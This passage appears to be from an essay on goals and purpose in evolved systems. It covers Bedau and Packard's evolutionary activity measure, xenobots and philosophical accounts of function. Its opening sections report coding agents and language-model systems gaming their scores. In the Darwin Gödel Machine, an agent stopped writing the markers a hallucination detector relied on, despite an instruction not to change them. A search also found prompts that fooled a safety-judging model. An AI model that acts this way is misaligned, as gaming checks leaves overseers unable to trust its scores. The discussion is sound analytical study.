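Alexander Novikov, who worked on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of similar exploits. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. Another found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov says that FunSearch "figured out" the address. But GenProg, which used random changes, produced a very similar program that deleted the files of correct answers, so an exploit of this kind is no evidence that anything intended it. Novikov's explanation is that executable code offers more ways to interfere with the scoring than simpler objects do, which would be true of both FunSearch and GenProg.

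Dharna and colleagues argue that language models "supercharge" these failures. A good example is ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs. The first model began to add comments listing skills that the code didn't use, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code. Random mutation would almost never produce a plausible false comment, so the example supports the claim that language models make new kinds of exploit possible. But a set of anecdotes can't show that exploits have become more frequent.

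### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of software repair tasks, up from 20 per cent.

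In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve a fix for a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up a software tool call and its results instead of using the tool. To detect this, the researchers had each agent put markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points.

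After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing imaginary tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. With no markers to imitate, the model produced none, so the detector found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that such hacking was more frequent when they left it visible.

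That remark is the most informative evidence so far about intention. Random mutation doesn't depend on the scoring code, so hiding the code wouldn't affect which edits appear. If hiding it does change the edits, the step that produces variations is using information about the score. This resembles Dickinson's experiment, which tested whether the rats' behaviour changed when the value of its result did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues give no rates, and a model might write code to suit a visible test, as programmers often do, without aiming to defeat it.

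The perfect-scoring agent is harder to judge. It broke an instruction, so "cheat" fits it better than it fits a falling tower. But a comment in the edited code gives a harmless reason for the change, describing the new version as using a "structured format instead of text markers". The language model may have been tidying up, with selection then favouring the result because it scored well, which is the same explanation as for Krcah's pole. Or the model may have worked out how the detector functioned and written an innocent-sounding comment. To find out, a researcher could repeat the same modification of the agent's parent many times, with the detector visible in some runs and hidden in others, and compare how often the markers disappear.

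### What changes when variation can have a goal

A language model that writes an edit because it expects the edit to raise the score comes close to having the inner representation of a goal that Okasha looks for. Lehman and colleagues could say that evolution as a whole lacked foresight because neither mutation nor selection involved any. In the newer systems, where a language model writes the edits, this is true only of selection, which still compares scores and copies the winners. So it may be literally true that the model tried to raise the score, but saying that evolution tried to is still a figure of speech.

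A program that FunSearch evolves to build a mathematical object has no more of a goal than Sims's towers had, even if the edits that produced it were purposeful. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, the evolved program is also the agent that makes the next edit, so any goal behind that edit is also the program's goal.

One of its successors, Hyperagents, also lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides selection by the productivity of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. The designers built this score to give some weight to later generations.

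Language models are also used to guard against such hacks. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent read each candidate's code and bar suspected hacks from becoming parents. This agent has to judge whether the code "genuinely addresses" the problem, so its instructions describe the designer's goal in a way that the score does not. The agent could still make mistakes, and selection would favour candidates that benefit from them. Rainbow Teaming, a system that evolved prompts to provoke unsafe answers from a language model, used a second model to estimate how unsafe each answer was. Dharna and colleagues report that the search also found prompts that made the second model call safe answers unsafe.

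It is also unclear how much evolution contributes to these systems' success. Novikov says that the models in FunSearch were simple and contained little information about the mathematics, so he credits its creativity to "hill climbing in the code space". *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a language model for many independent answers can often match evolutionary search while generating a fraction of the text. In those cases, saying "evolution found a solution" credits selection with something the model could have written without it.

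## Bedau and Packard's bugs, and a measure of purpose

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) argued that some evolved behaviour in a computer is literally goal-directed, and that one can measure how much of it a population produces. By contrast, writers who say that evolved creatures "cheat" can usually call it a figure of speech. Mark Bedau is a philosopher, and Norman Packard is the physicist who distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic adaptation. They took their approach from the physics of heat. Temperature is a property of a gas rather than of any single molecule, and they looked for a similar quantity for a whole evolving population.

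### The bugs' world

The model is a grid of 128 by 128 sites, each of which holds between 0 and 255 units of food. Every second time step, the computer drops a heap of food at a random place, 250 units deep at the centre and thinning to nothing at a distance of a fifth of the world's width. A bug eats up to 50 units at a time. It pays 10 units per time step for staying alive and another 10 for each unit of distance it moves, and it dies when its store runs out. A bug that takes three steps to a full mouthful is therefore 10 units better off, while one that takes six steps to the same meal is 20 units worse off. A bug with 1,000 units in store produces two offspring. (Two neighbouring bugs with at least 800 units each may also mix their genes.)

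Each bug senses the food at five sites, its own and the four next to it, and distinguishes four levels at each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible situations. The bug carries a table with one gene for each situation, which sets how far the bug moves (up to 15 steps) and in which of 16 directions. In an earlier version of the model, a built-in rule moved every bug towards the most food, but these bugs have no such rule. At the start, three-quarters of their genes specify no movement and the rest specify random moves. When a bug reproduces, the computer changes about a tenth of the offspring's table at random. Nobody scores the bugs, so any good way of finding food has to arise by intrinsic adaptation.

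### Counting how often bugs use their genes

Bedau and Packard attached a counter to every gene in every bug. It starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time the bug encounters the situation the gene covers and responds as the gene specifies. Offspring inherit the count along with the gene, but a mutation in the gene resets it to 0. The counter records how often a lineage has used the gene since the gene arose.

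- *N*(*t*, *u*) is the share of all genes in the population whose count is *u* at time *t*.
- *P*(*t*, *u*), the net persistence, is the share whose count is at least *u*.
- *A*(*t*), the evolutionary activity, is how steeply *P* falls at a chosen threshold *u*₀:

*A*(*t*) = −∂*P*(*t*, *u*)/∂*u*, at *u* = *u*₀.

Counts are whole numbers, so the slope reduces to *P*(*t*, *u*₀) − *P*(*t*, *u*₀ + 1), the share of genes whose count is exactly *u*₀. Suppose a population has ten genes and the threshold is 5.

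| Time | Counts of the ten genes | *P*(*t*, 5) | *P*(*t*, 6) | *A*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 8, 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At time 1, two bugs carry copies of a gene that their lineage has used five times, so activity is 0.2. By time 2, each bug has used its copy once more. Both copies still count towards persistence, but they have passed the threshold, so activity falls to 0. At time 3, another gene reaches a count of 5 and activity rises to 0.1. Well-used genes therefore count towards activity only when they reach the threshold, even if they persist afterwards.

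Bedau and Packard's chart shows time running to the right and usage running upwards, with darker shading for larger shares of the genes. A group of genes in steady use appears as a dark band that climbs to the right, which they call an activity wave. The more often the bugs use the genes, the steeper the band. If the bugs stop using them, the band runs flat until mutation removes the genes. For their own run, Bedau and Packard chose a threshold of 75 by looking at the chart, because most useless genes had disappeared before reaching that count. New waves continued to form when they ran the model for longer.

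### From use to purpose

Bedau and Packard distinguish behaviour that is useful from behaviour that occurs because it is useful, and count only the second as goal-directed. If a mutation causes a bug to make a new move that happens to lead it to food, the move is useful but not yet goal-directed. It becomes goal-directed once its usefulness helps to explain why bugs still make it.

The counters are supposed to show when this has happened. Moving uses up food, so a bug whose gene sends it to bare ground loses food every time it uses that gene, and its line tends to die out. If a lineage has used a gene many times and still carries it, the gene has probably brought in at least as much food as it used up. In that case, the gene is there because the behaviour it produces helped the bug's ancestors. The behaviour therefore occurs because it is beneficial, which makes it goal-directed by Bedau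 and Packard's definition, even though the bug has only one response to each situation and cannot deliberate. They place such instinctive behaviour at one end of a spectrum that has conscious deliberation at the other.

This is close to the account of selected-effect functions, with the added requirement that the effect be good for something. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau defends that requirement by returning to the marble in the bowl. Ernest Nagel had tried to exclude the marble by requiring a goal-directed system to depend on independent variables. Bedau replies with a series of pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and another has a steel weight with a magnet underneath. He adds parts until the length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These pendulums have extra variables, but none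 has any more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

He concludes that the marble has no goal because nothing benefits when it returns to the bottom, not because it is too simple. If an animal used an organ like a marble in a bowl to keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system.

Bedau uses "good for" to mean that the beneficiary has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else cares about. Water is good for a plant in this sense. Water running into a bath keeps the whirlpool over the drain going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau grants that explaining the difference would take a theory of value, and he doesn't supply one. The argument about the bugs needs such a theory, because a bug is a table of moves and a number that the computer adds to and subtracts from, and it isn't obvious whether that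 is more like the plant or the whirlpool.

### Four objections to teleology

Bedau and Packard quote J. B. S. Haldane's joke that a biologist can't live without teleology but doesn't want to be seen with it in public. They answer four of the usual reasons for being embarrassed by teleology.

Some object that teleology is anthropomorphic because it credits nature with a mind, either a designer's or the organism's own. Bedau and Packard reply that a goal need not be conscious. The bugs are not aware that food benefits them, but their survival depends on finding it, so finding food can still be their goal. They add that a richer model, in which bugs formed sub-goals during their lives, could produce mental goals as well. The reply works for anyone who accepts their definition, which doesn't mention minds.

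Bedau and Packard attribute goals to the organisms' behaviour rather than to selection. They reject the idea that evolution has a plan for each species, because what evolves among the bugs depends on random mutations and on whatever works in that environment at the time. Their remark that "a biosphere inevitably exhibits teleology" is easy to misread as saying that evolution has such a plan.

Bedau and Packard answer the objection that a future goal cannot cause present behaviour by saying, as defenders of selected-effect functions do, that past benefits cause it. For someone looking at many generations at once, saying that bugs make a move because it leads to food is a harmless summary of how those past benefits produced the behaviour.

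The remaining objection is that calling something beneficial is subjective. Bedau and Packard answer that an organism's ability to survive and reproduce is an objective measure of its welfare, and they count nothing else as welfare in the model. Bedau adds that what is good for a plant is not a moral question, and that people can investigate whether a plant is flourishing. That seems right about plants. But survival and reproduction can measure a bug's welfare only if the bug has a welfare. Being able to last or perish doesn't show that it has one, since a whirlpool can also last or perish.

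### Whether well-used genes are useful genes

We can infer that a gene is beneficial from its use only if using it drains the bug's store, and some genes drain almost nothing. A gene that makes the bug stay put uses up no units on movement. A bug with 800 units in store could use such a gene on bare ground 75 times before it starved. The gene would then reach the threshold within one lifetime, whether or not staying put benefited the bug. Food falls often enough that a single wait that long is unlikely, but the uses need not be consecutive.

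Genes can also build up high counts by being inherited alongside useful ones, as the stray zeros were in the Royal Road experiments. Bedau and Packard considered harmful genes that survive this way, and thought they would seldom last long enough to matter. In their run, mutation helps to remove them. A gene that selection does not preserve has a 90 per cent chance of coming through each asexual reproduction unchanged, and so about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. At lower mutation rates, such genes would last much longer.

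Later versions of the method estimate how long genes can last by chance. Bedau (1995), in *Three Illustrations of Artificial Life's Working Hypothesis*, ran a similar model in which the bugs still inherited genes but the computer chose all their moves at random. He measured how long a gene could survive in these conditions, and in the normal runs he counted a gene's uses only once it was older than that. In the random runs, genetic diversity stayed level for long periods and then changed abruptly. People usually attribute this pattern to adaptation, which was impossible in these runs.

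In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) instead used a "neutral shadow", a second population that runs alongside the real one. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, the computer copies a random member of the shadow population, and whenever one dies, it removes a random member. The shadow organisms do nothing else, so their genotypes can last a long time only by luck. The researchers therefore subtracted the shadow's activity from that of the real run. They set the threshold at the level of activity that was equally common in both populations. Bedau has also tested a generic neutral model meant for many different systems.

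A neutral shadow doesn't correct for genes that spread because they are inherited along with useful ones. Bedau acknowledges in *Artificial Life* that such genes can score higher than anything in the shadow. High activity in a cluster of genes is evidence that the cluster contains adaptations, but it doesn't show which genes they are.

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, found a more serious problem. He built two populations of 100 in which genes had no effect on success. In one, half of the individuals at any time were "favoured", making them five times as likely to survive and to become parents. The computer chose them at random, for up to 1,000 generations, and their offspring did not inherit the favour. In the other, each individual received a random fitness at birth. Those with high fitness lived long and had many offspring, so their genotypes lasted much longer than any in the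 shadow, where everyone had the same chances. Both populations scored well above their shadows even though no gene had benefited anyone, and their charts showed the long bands that Bedau and Packard call "telic waves", from the Greek word for a purpose.

The shadow therefore allows for evenly spread luck, but not for luck that stays with particular individuals. Bedau's 1995 method, which compares activity with and without the link between genes and behaviour, should do better on Miconi's populations. They have no such link, so the comparison would show no excess activity. But the method requires a researcher to control how the organisms behave, which is easy in a model and impossible with fossils. Miconi's own test for selection instead checks whether successful parents tend to have successful offspring.

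### The comparison with fossils

Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) wanted to compare models with nature, but no one can count how often extinct animals used their genes. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, they therefore measured activity by age instead of use. A component, such as a genotype or a family of species, adds one unit of activity for each unit of time it exists. Cumulative activity is the total for all components present. Three families that have existed for 10, 20 and 30 million years have a cumulative activity of 60, which is the number of families multiplied by their average age.

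They applied this to two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, and to two models. One model was Evita, a system of self-copying programs much like Tierra but without parasites. The other was a newer version of the bugs, in which food lies in 50 small blocks of nine sites each. Those bugs evolved longer circuits of jumps, which let more of them share a block. Neutral versions of both models had far less activity than the originals, though more variety, so adaptation clearly affected the score.

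Cumulative activity in the fossil record has risen at an increasing rate since the Cambrian, but in the models it showed no long-term trend after the early improvements. Bedau and colleagues concluded that the models lack something the biosphere has, and they suspect it is the way new organisms create opportunities for others.

Part of this striking contrast may come from the data. Since the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, the fossil increase has come mainly from growth in the number of families, not in their average age. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that there are also more fossils to study from recent periods than from older ones. The fossil families also had no neutral comparison. In their 1998 paper, Bedau and colleagues argue that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a trace, but a neutral comparison would be needed to test that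 assumption. In the models, much of the later activity came from equally good genotypes that replaced one another by chance. The 1997 paper therefore treats cumulative activity as a sign of continuing success, not of new adaptations.

The 1998 paper sorts evolving systems into three classes. A class 1 system shows no more activity than its shadow. A class 2 system shows more, but the total stays within limits. In a class 3 system, the total grows without limit. Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and found that it belonged to class 1 or class 2 depending on the settings. Only the fossil record reached class 3. Bedau and colleagues called building an artificial class 3 system one of the field's highest priorities. Other researchers have since applied the statistics to many systems, and some have widened class 3 to include systems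 whose average activity grows without limit even if their diversity does not.

### Purpose or adaptation

Even a perfect version of the measure would identify only genes that persist because of their benefits. Biologists call such traits adaptations, and the later papers describe the statistics as measuring adaptation. Bedau offers these statistics as an answer to Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who complained in 1979 that biologists assume traits are adaptations without testing it. Activity well above the neutral level is evidence that a trait is an adaptation, even if nobody knows what the trait is for. This is useful to a biologist but strange in a measure of purpose, because the measure can indicate that a behaviour has a goal without indicating what the goal is.

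The word "goal" also encourages false predictions about the bugs. If an experimenter changed the world so that a well-tested move now led away from food, a bug would keep making that move, like a rat that presses a lever from habit, until it starved. Bedau and Packard accept that the bugs are inflexible in this way.

Their account also distinguishes between bugs that behave identically. When a mutation recreates a gene that other bugs already have, the new copy's counter starts at 0. Two bugs may then make the same move in the same situation, but only the one with the older gene counts as acting towards a goal. This distinction is reasonable if "goal-directed" means that a behaviour has a selected-effect function, but misleading if readers take the term to describe what the bug will do next.

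Bedau and Packard propose counting many things besides genes, including chemicals in a soup, theorems used to prove other theorems, and citations of scientific articles. All of these could produce activity waves, but they consider a wave purposive only if the persistence it reflects has value. A gene's persistence reflects food for the bugs, whereas an article gains nothing from being cited. Bedau and Packard think it is intuitively clear in many systems whether persistence has value, and they leave the question open for the rest because no existing theory of value covers them all. *A*(*t*) therefore cannot measure purpose by itself, because someone must first decide whether anything benefits, and *A*(*t*) doesn't help with that decision.

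Bedau and Packard also proposed using activity as a test for life, modelled on Alan Turing's test for thinking but without human judges. They call a system "vital" if its activity is positive, and suggest that any system containing living things is vital. Sterile mules fit this claim because they come from a biosphere that evolves. An ecosystem that had stopped evolving would be a counterexample, since its activity would fall to zero while its inhabitants went on living. Bedau and Packard admit this, but expect that real biospheres never stay in such a state indefinitely.

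Another weakness of the test is that a positive result doesn't show that a system contains living things. Bedau and Packard treat vitality as necessary for life but not sufficient. The ideas in an active mind, for example, can form a vital system without being alive. A result of zero doesn't rule out living things either, because an ecosystem that has stopped evolving scores zero but still contains them.

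## Xenobots, and whether evolved designs have purposes of their own

A xenobot is a clump of living frog cells, a little under a millimetre long, that moves about in a dish of water. It is named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. *Biological Robots* (2023) gives the more formal term, "reconfigurable organism", by analogy with robots made of modules that engineers can rearrange. Bedau and Packard's bugs were only tables of numbers, so it was hard to say whether anything could be good for them. A xenobot is living tissue, but people chose its shape with the help of an evolutionary algorithm, and it is disputed whether its behaviour serves any purpose other than theirs.

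### From a simulated body to a living one

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, started with a desired behaviour and two kinds of simulated building block, passive ones for skin and contracting ones for heart muscle. Their algorithm assembled random bodies from the blocks, simulated each one, and replaced the poorer performers with altered copies of the better ones. For locomotion, it scored each body by its distance from its starting point after ten seconds. They ran the algorithm 100 times from different random populations and took the best body from each run.

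At first the researchers could not build the designs that evolved. The simulated bodies ran on dry land with finely timed muscles, and their bounding gaits kept them off the ground for an average of 47 per cent of each cycle. Real xenobots sink and stay in contact with the bottom of the dish. The researchers therefore simulated the bodies under water and gave each muscle block a random timing, so a body could travel well only if its shape and muscle placement compensated. The new designs touched the ground 93 per cent of the time.

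The researchers then ranked the best designs by how well they kept moving when the computer scrambled the timing again. They rejected any that were more than half muscle, and any that depended on notches too narrow to last in living tissue, which closes small gaps.

To build a design, the researchers took stem cells from frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump with fine forceps and a hot wire. They placed cells that would become heart muscle between layers of future skin. They also stopped the skin from growing cilia, the tiny beating hairs that would otherwise have moved the body, so any movement came from the muscle. The finished bodies lived for days or weeks without food.

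| Behaviour | In simulation | In the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Bodies evolved that travelled well despite random muscle timing | Six copies of one design moved in the predicted direction |
| Object manipulation | Bodies evolved simple appendages for discarding target objects | Moving bodies pushed loose particles into piles |
| Object transport | Bodies evolved that carried an object in a pouch | The researchers built a body with a hole through it, but without muscle |
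| Collective behaviour | Pairs collided, circled each other and separated | Pairs did the same |

The researchers tested only locomotion thoroughly. They recorded the six bodies 27 times the right way up and 22 times upside down, for ten minutes each. The bodies travelled much less far upside down, as the simulated design had, so their movement depended on the design rather than luck.

### Popa's argument

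Engineers often call a robot autonomous if it works without human intervention. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, considers a more demanding sense, in which an autonomous system acts to achieve goals in its environment or even sets them. Some researchers build artificial creatures hoping to understand this kind of autonomy in animals. Popa argues against their assumption that artificial creatures and animals differ only in degree.

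1. If the difference were only one of degree, the same type of explanation should be available for behaviour in artificial life and in organisms.
2. In organisms, evolutionary history explains what a behaviour is for. In artificial life it cannot, because there is no evolutionary history.
3. Therefore the difference is not only one of degree.

According to Popa, artificial life has the experimenter's criterion instead. Kriegman and colleagues write of a "desired behavior" and hope others will use their method to make living machines that deliver drugs or help clean up the environment. Popa concludes that such creatures work more like an extension of human agency. Any autonomy a researcher finds in one may be only what people put there.

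The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful, because explaining how a behaviour came to exist is different from explaining how a creature controls it. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, recalls a well-known thought experiment about a lion that forms by chance from the molecules of a swamp and is indistinguishable from other lions. This lion has no evolutionary history, yet it would stalk a zebra and change course when the zebra turned. It would be strange to say that its autonomy differed in kind from an ordinary lion's.

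Popa considers one alternative that needs no history, Robert Cummins's account of functions as contributions to a larger system, but objects that it drops the question of purpose. That is true of Cummins's account, but Nagel's behavioural account of goals and Okasha's suggestion about inner representations are accounts of purpose that also concern the creature as it is now.

### Cows and seedless watermelons

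Kingma's own subject is a simple cell that engineers would design and make from scratch, which has not yet been done. Other philosophers, including John Basl and Sune Holm, have argued that selection by people is not natural selection, so such a cell could have engineering functions but no selected-effect biological functions. Kingma disagrees, and she begins her argument with farming.

Holstein cows give far more milk than their calves need. The surplus benefits the farmer, but Holsteins have also outcompeted other cows by producing it, just as flowers have spread by producing nectar for bees, and aphids by feeding the ants that protect them. Kingma reasons that if the function of nectar is to attract bees, then the surplus milk has the function of getting people to protect and breed Holsteins.

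A designed cell also has no parents, and she answers this objection with the example of seedless watermelons. Growers produce them by crossing two lines that have seeds, and keep doing so because people liked earlier seedless melons. Seedlessness therefore passes from one generation to the next through the growers' knowledge. No people are involved in the case of soldier ants, which descend from queens and males that never had a soldier's traits, yet nobody denies that those traits have functions. Like the growers' knowledge, scientific papers and computer files could carry a designed cell's features from one version to the next.

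Kingma does not discuss xenobots, but her reasoning extends to them. The computer copied simulated bodies that travelled far, and people then built living versions of one. On her view, the placement of that body's muscle has the function of moving it.

Popa replies that breeders start with traits that natural selection has already shaped, and that the functions they add are modified ones that serve human interests rather than the traits' proper functions. She also points out that the relationship is one-sided, since people intended cows to give more milk but cows did not intend people to digest it.

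The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't explain why an intention should prevent a trait from having a function. A peahen's preferences help explain the peacock's tail, and biologists still say the tail is for attracting mates. Garson, who criticised talk of a "goal of evolution" in research on ageing, accepts in a 2024 paper that selection involving minds can produce functions. The function of such a trait then depends on the history of selection, not on anyone's present wishes.

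Functions can also differ from the designer's intentions. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, but the poles in his simulation spread because toppling raised one end. The early xenobot designs bounded because bounding had carried their simulated ancestors a long way, though it was useless to the researchers who had to build the bodies from frog cells. If functions in artificial systems were just human intentions, the bounding would have had no function.

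### Whether artificial selection is natural selection

Defining natural selection to exclude guidance by an agent is still possible, but wheat shows why it is awkward for a theory of functions. Most grasses scatter their seeds, but Kingma notes that the husk of wheat keeps them together, which makes harvesting easier. If early farmers picked out such plants on purpose, the trait arose by artificial selection. If they instead gathered whatever seed had not yet fallen and sowed some of it the next year, nobody guided the process, though the same plants spread because of the same effect. It would be odd if the husk's function depended on what the farmers intended.

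The distinction between natural and artificial selection is useful for other purposes. Darwin's theory explains apparent design without a designer, and a breeder with a plan is something like a designer. A biologist can therefore keep artificial selection separate and still accept that surplus milk has a function. Kingma goes further and thinks that if "natural" is defined broadly enough to include human selection, theories of function might as well leave the word out.

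Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, also separates the two questions. He takes no position on how to define natural selection, and argues that functions can come from other kinds of selection. On the usual account, a trait needs a history of copying to have a function. Garson requires only that it outlasted its rivals because of something it did. His main example is connections between brain cells, which do not reproduce, though some last longer than others.

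Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't for resisting erosion. To exclude such cases, Garson's 2024 paper requires a population whose members are of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Even rocks that grind each other down in a tumbler fail this test, because none uses up anything the others need.

Popa answers that Garson's theory is about biological functions, not artefacts. Garson does limit it this way, but the process he describes can occur in a computer. Most evolutionary algorithms keep the population at a fixed size, so one candidate's copies take places that another's might have filled. The selection of xenobot designs after the evolutionary runs, when the computer was no longer copying anything, is a borderline case. The rule against too much muscle applied to each design separately, much as the sea wears down each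 rock separately. The ranking by robustness did make designs compete for the attention of the people who built them, though it is a stretch to call that attention a resource the designs used.

### Selection by taste, by score and by neither

Popa's second premise, that artificial life has no evolutionary history, can be checked against actual systems. Her example is a program from Karl Sims's *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), which predates his work on the towers that fell over. Each image comes from a formula that gives every point a colour based on its coordinates. The computer displays a grid of images, the user picks one or two, and the computer fills the next grid with altered copies. A mutation might replace an absolute value with a cosine, or multiply a coordinate by 0.3. Populations contained only 20 to 40 images, partly because a person had to look at them all.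 Sims writes that there is no single best image, since success depends on human opinion.

Popa says that aesthetic preferences are hard to fit into a framework based on natural selection. Only the user's taste explains the choices, but the images have ancestors, and a swirl may be present now because users liked the swirls in earlier images. In that case the swirl has a history of selection, and its function is to please the user. Such functions are hard to establish, because a chosen image passes on features that the user disliked or never noticed along with the ones that led the user to choose it. The example also reveals little about autonomy, since images don't behave.

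When a written score determines selection, as in the xenobot simulations, nobody chooses the individual parents. Popa argues that this still differs from biological selection because the candidates survive by meeting the programmer's criterion, not because of an effect of their traits. This contrast is false, because a simulated body met the criterion by travelling far, and it travelled far because of where its muscle was. That arrangement of muscle therefore spread because of its effect. Popa also says that the candidates only mimic the behaviour in question, which is fair because their movement was simulated. But the computer actually copied some designs and deleted others, so the designs have a real history of selection.

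The premise is false for programs that copy themselves, such as those in Tierra and Avida. A mutation that makes such a program copy itself faster can spread even if nobody wanted it to. Gross et al. (2009) suggest a better distinction, observing that many artificial systems rely on a central algorithm to decide which organisms reproduce, whereas natural evolution does not. Popa could reply that people still designed the programs' world for reasons of their own. But farmers also shape the conditions in which weeds evolve, and nobody concludes that the weeds' traits serve the farmers' purposes.

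Her premise is most plausible for the living xenobots. They have no ancestors that moved as they do, unless one accepts Kingma's indirect kind of reproduction, but their cells have a long history in frogs. Kriegman and colleagues report that xenobots close their own wounds. By Nagel's standard, this is the most goal-directed thing they do, because it restores the body after a disturbance. No one had selected designs for this ability. The tissue's tendency to close gaps also hindered the designers, who had to reject bodies with narrow notches, so it is hard to see it as an extension of human agency.

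Frogs did not evolve to make the piles of particles, and the designs for locomotion had not been scored on making them. The piles were a side effect of movement. A behaviour without an evolutionary history may therefore have no purpose at all, a possibility that Popa's choice between nature's purposes and human ones leaves out.

Even if the second premise is false, it follows only that artificial creatures can have functions, not that they have goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the difference by comparing two learning systems. AlexNet learned to label images, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games, and could come to favour a move that scored nothing immediately but made later points possible. Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because its learning favoured outputs for what they led to. Xenobots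 did not learn in this way, and their muscle contracts regardless of where it moves them. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) nevertheless credits xenobots with agency and "goal-orientation", citing their movement, collective action, regeneration and memory of their environment. Regeneration gives the claim some support, but movement supports it only if the xenobot would adjust its movement to reach something.

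### Xenobots that assemble more xenobots

Popa allowed that xenobots might teach us about natural autonomy if they could do something entirely different from what people had designed them to do. A year later, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) reported a possible example in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. These xenobots were plain spheres of about 3,000 skin cells that swam with cilia, and nobody had designed their shape. The researchers already knew that such bodies gather loose particles into piles, so they replaced the particles with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. Twelve spheres swam among the cells and pushed some of them into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming spheres. Without the parent spheres, the loose cells formed no offspring.

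The offspring were smaller in each generation, and the process soon stopped. Four of five trials produced one generation and the other produced two. To extend it, the researchers evolved new parent shapes in simulation, with the score

*f* = *s* / *p* + *g*,

where *g* is the number of generations completed, *s* is the size of the largest pile at the end, and *p* is the size a pile needs to become an offspring. The threshold was 108 simulated blocks, so a group that produced one generation and then a pile of 81 blocks scored 1.75. The fraction rewarded shapes that nearly managed another round. One of the best shapes was a C, whose mouth collects loose cells. When the researchers carved real xenobots into this shape, three trials gave two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection had cut short the trial that gave two.

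Kriegman and colleagues stress that the spheres' ability to replicate did not evolve by selection, so it has no selected-effect function, even though replication looks like what organisms are for. The ability partly meets Popa's condition, because nobody built it into the spheres, although people did supply the loose cells to see whether replication would occur. The C shape, by contrast, was selected in simulation for producing more generations. But living C-shaped parents produce spherical offspring, so the shape isn't inherited in the dish.

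Family terms hide the fact that xenobot offspring don't inherit their parents' shape. In an account from the University of Vermont, Kriegman says that the parents "built children, who built grandchildren", and so on to great-great-grandchildren. The number of generations is right, but a reader who knows only that the parents looked like Pac-Man will expect the children to look like him too.

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) says that in producing the frog's genome, evolution "learned" how to make not just a frog, but cells that can also assemble into a free-moving creature. In literal terms, selection favoured genomes that built successful frogs, and the cells those genomes produce can do other things when removed from the embryo. Flexible cells may well have helped frogs to develop and heal. But "learned" suggests that selection also favoured the ability to form a xenobot, and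 there is no evidence that any frog left more offspring because its skin cells could do so.

Before the 2021 experiments, Popa doubted that reproduction would give xenobots functions of their own, since it might amount to selective breeding. The experiments did involve some selection. After each round, people moved the offspring to a fresh dish and chose the largest as the next parents. But choosing parents changes a population only if their offspring inherit the traits they were chosen for, and the experiments did not show that the spheres' large size was heritable.

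## Two evolved controllers with equal scores, and whether either has a goal

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks what it would take for a simulated creature, which she calls an animat, to have goals of its own. Theiumats' brains have at most 256 possible states, which makes the question easier to examine. Two of the animats achieved perfect scores on the same task with different wiring. She argues that only one of the two contains anything that could have a goal.

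### The block-catching task

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) describe the experiment in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. An animat is three units wide and moves along the bottom of a grid 16 units wide and 36 high, whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting one unit left or right with each step down. The animat has a sensor at each end, with a one-unit gap between them. Each sensor switches on when part of a block is directly above it. Up to four hidden elements connect the sensors to two motors, which move the animat left or right. Every element is either on or off, and fixed logical rules determine its next state.

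The task is to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the wide blocks can switch on both sensors at once, so the sensors sometimes show a block's size directly. The animat needs some memory because it can't detect a block's direction in a single step.

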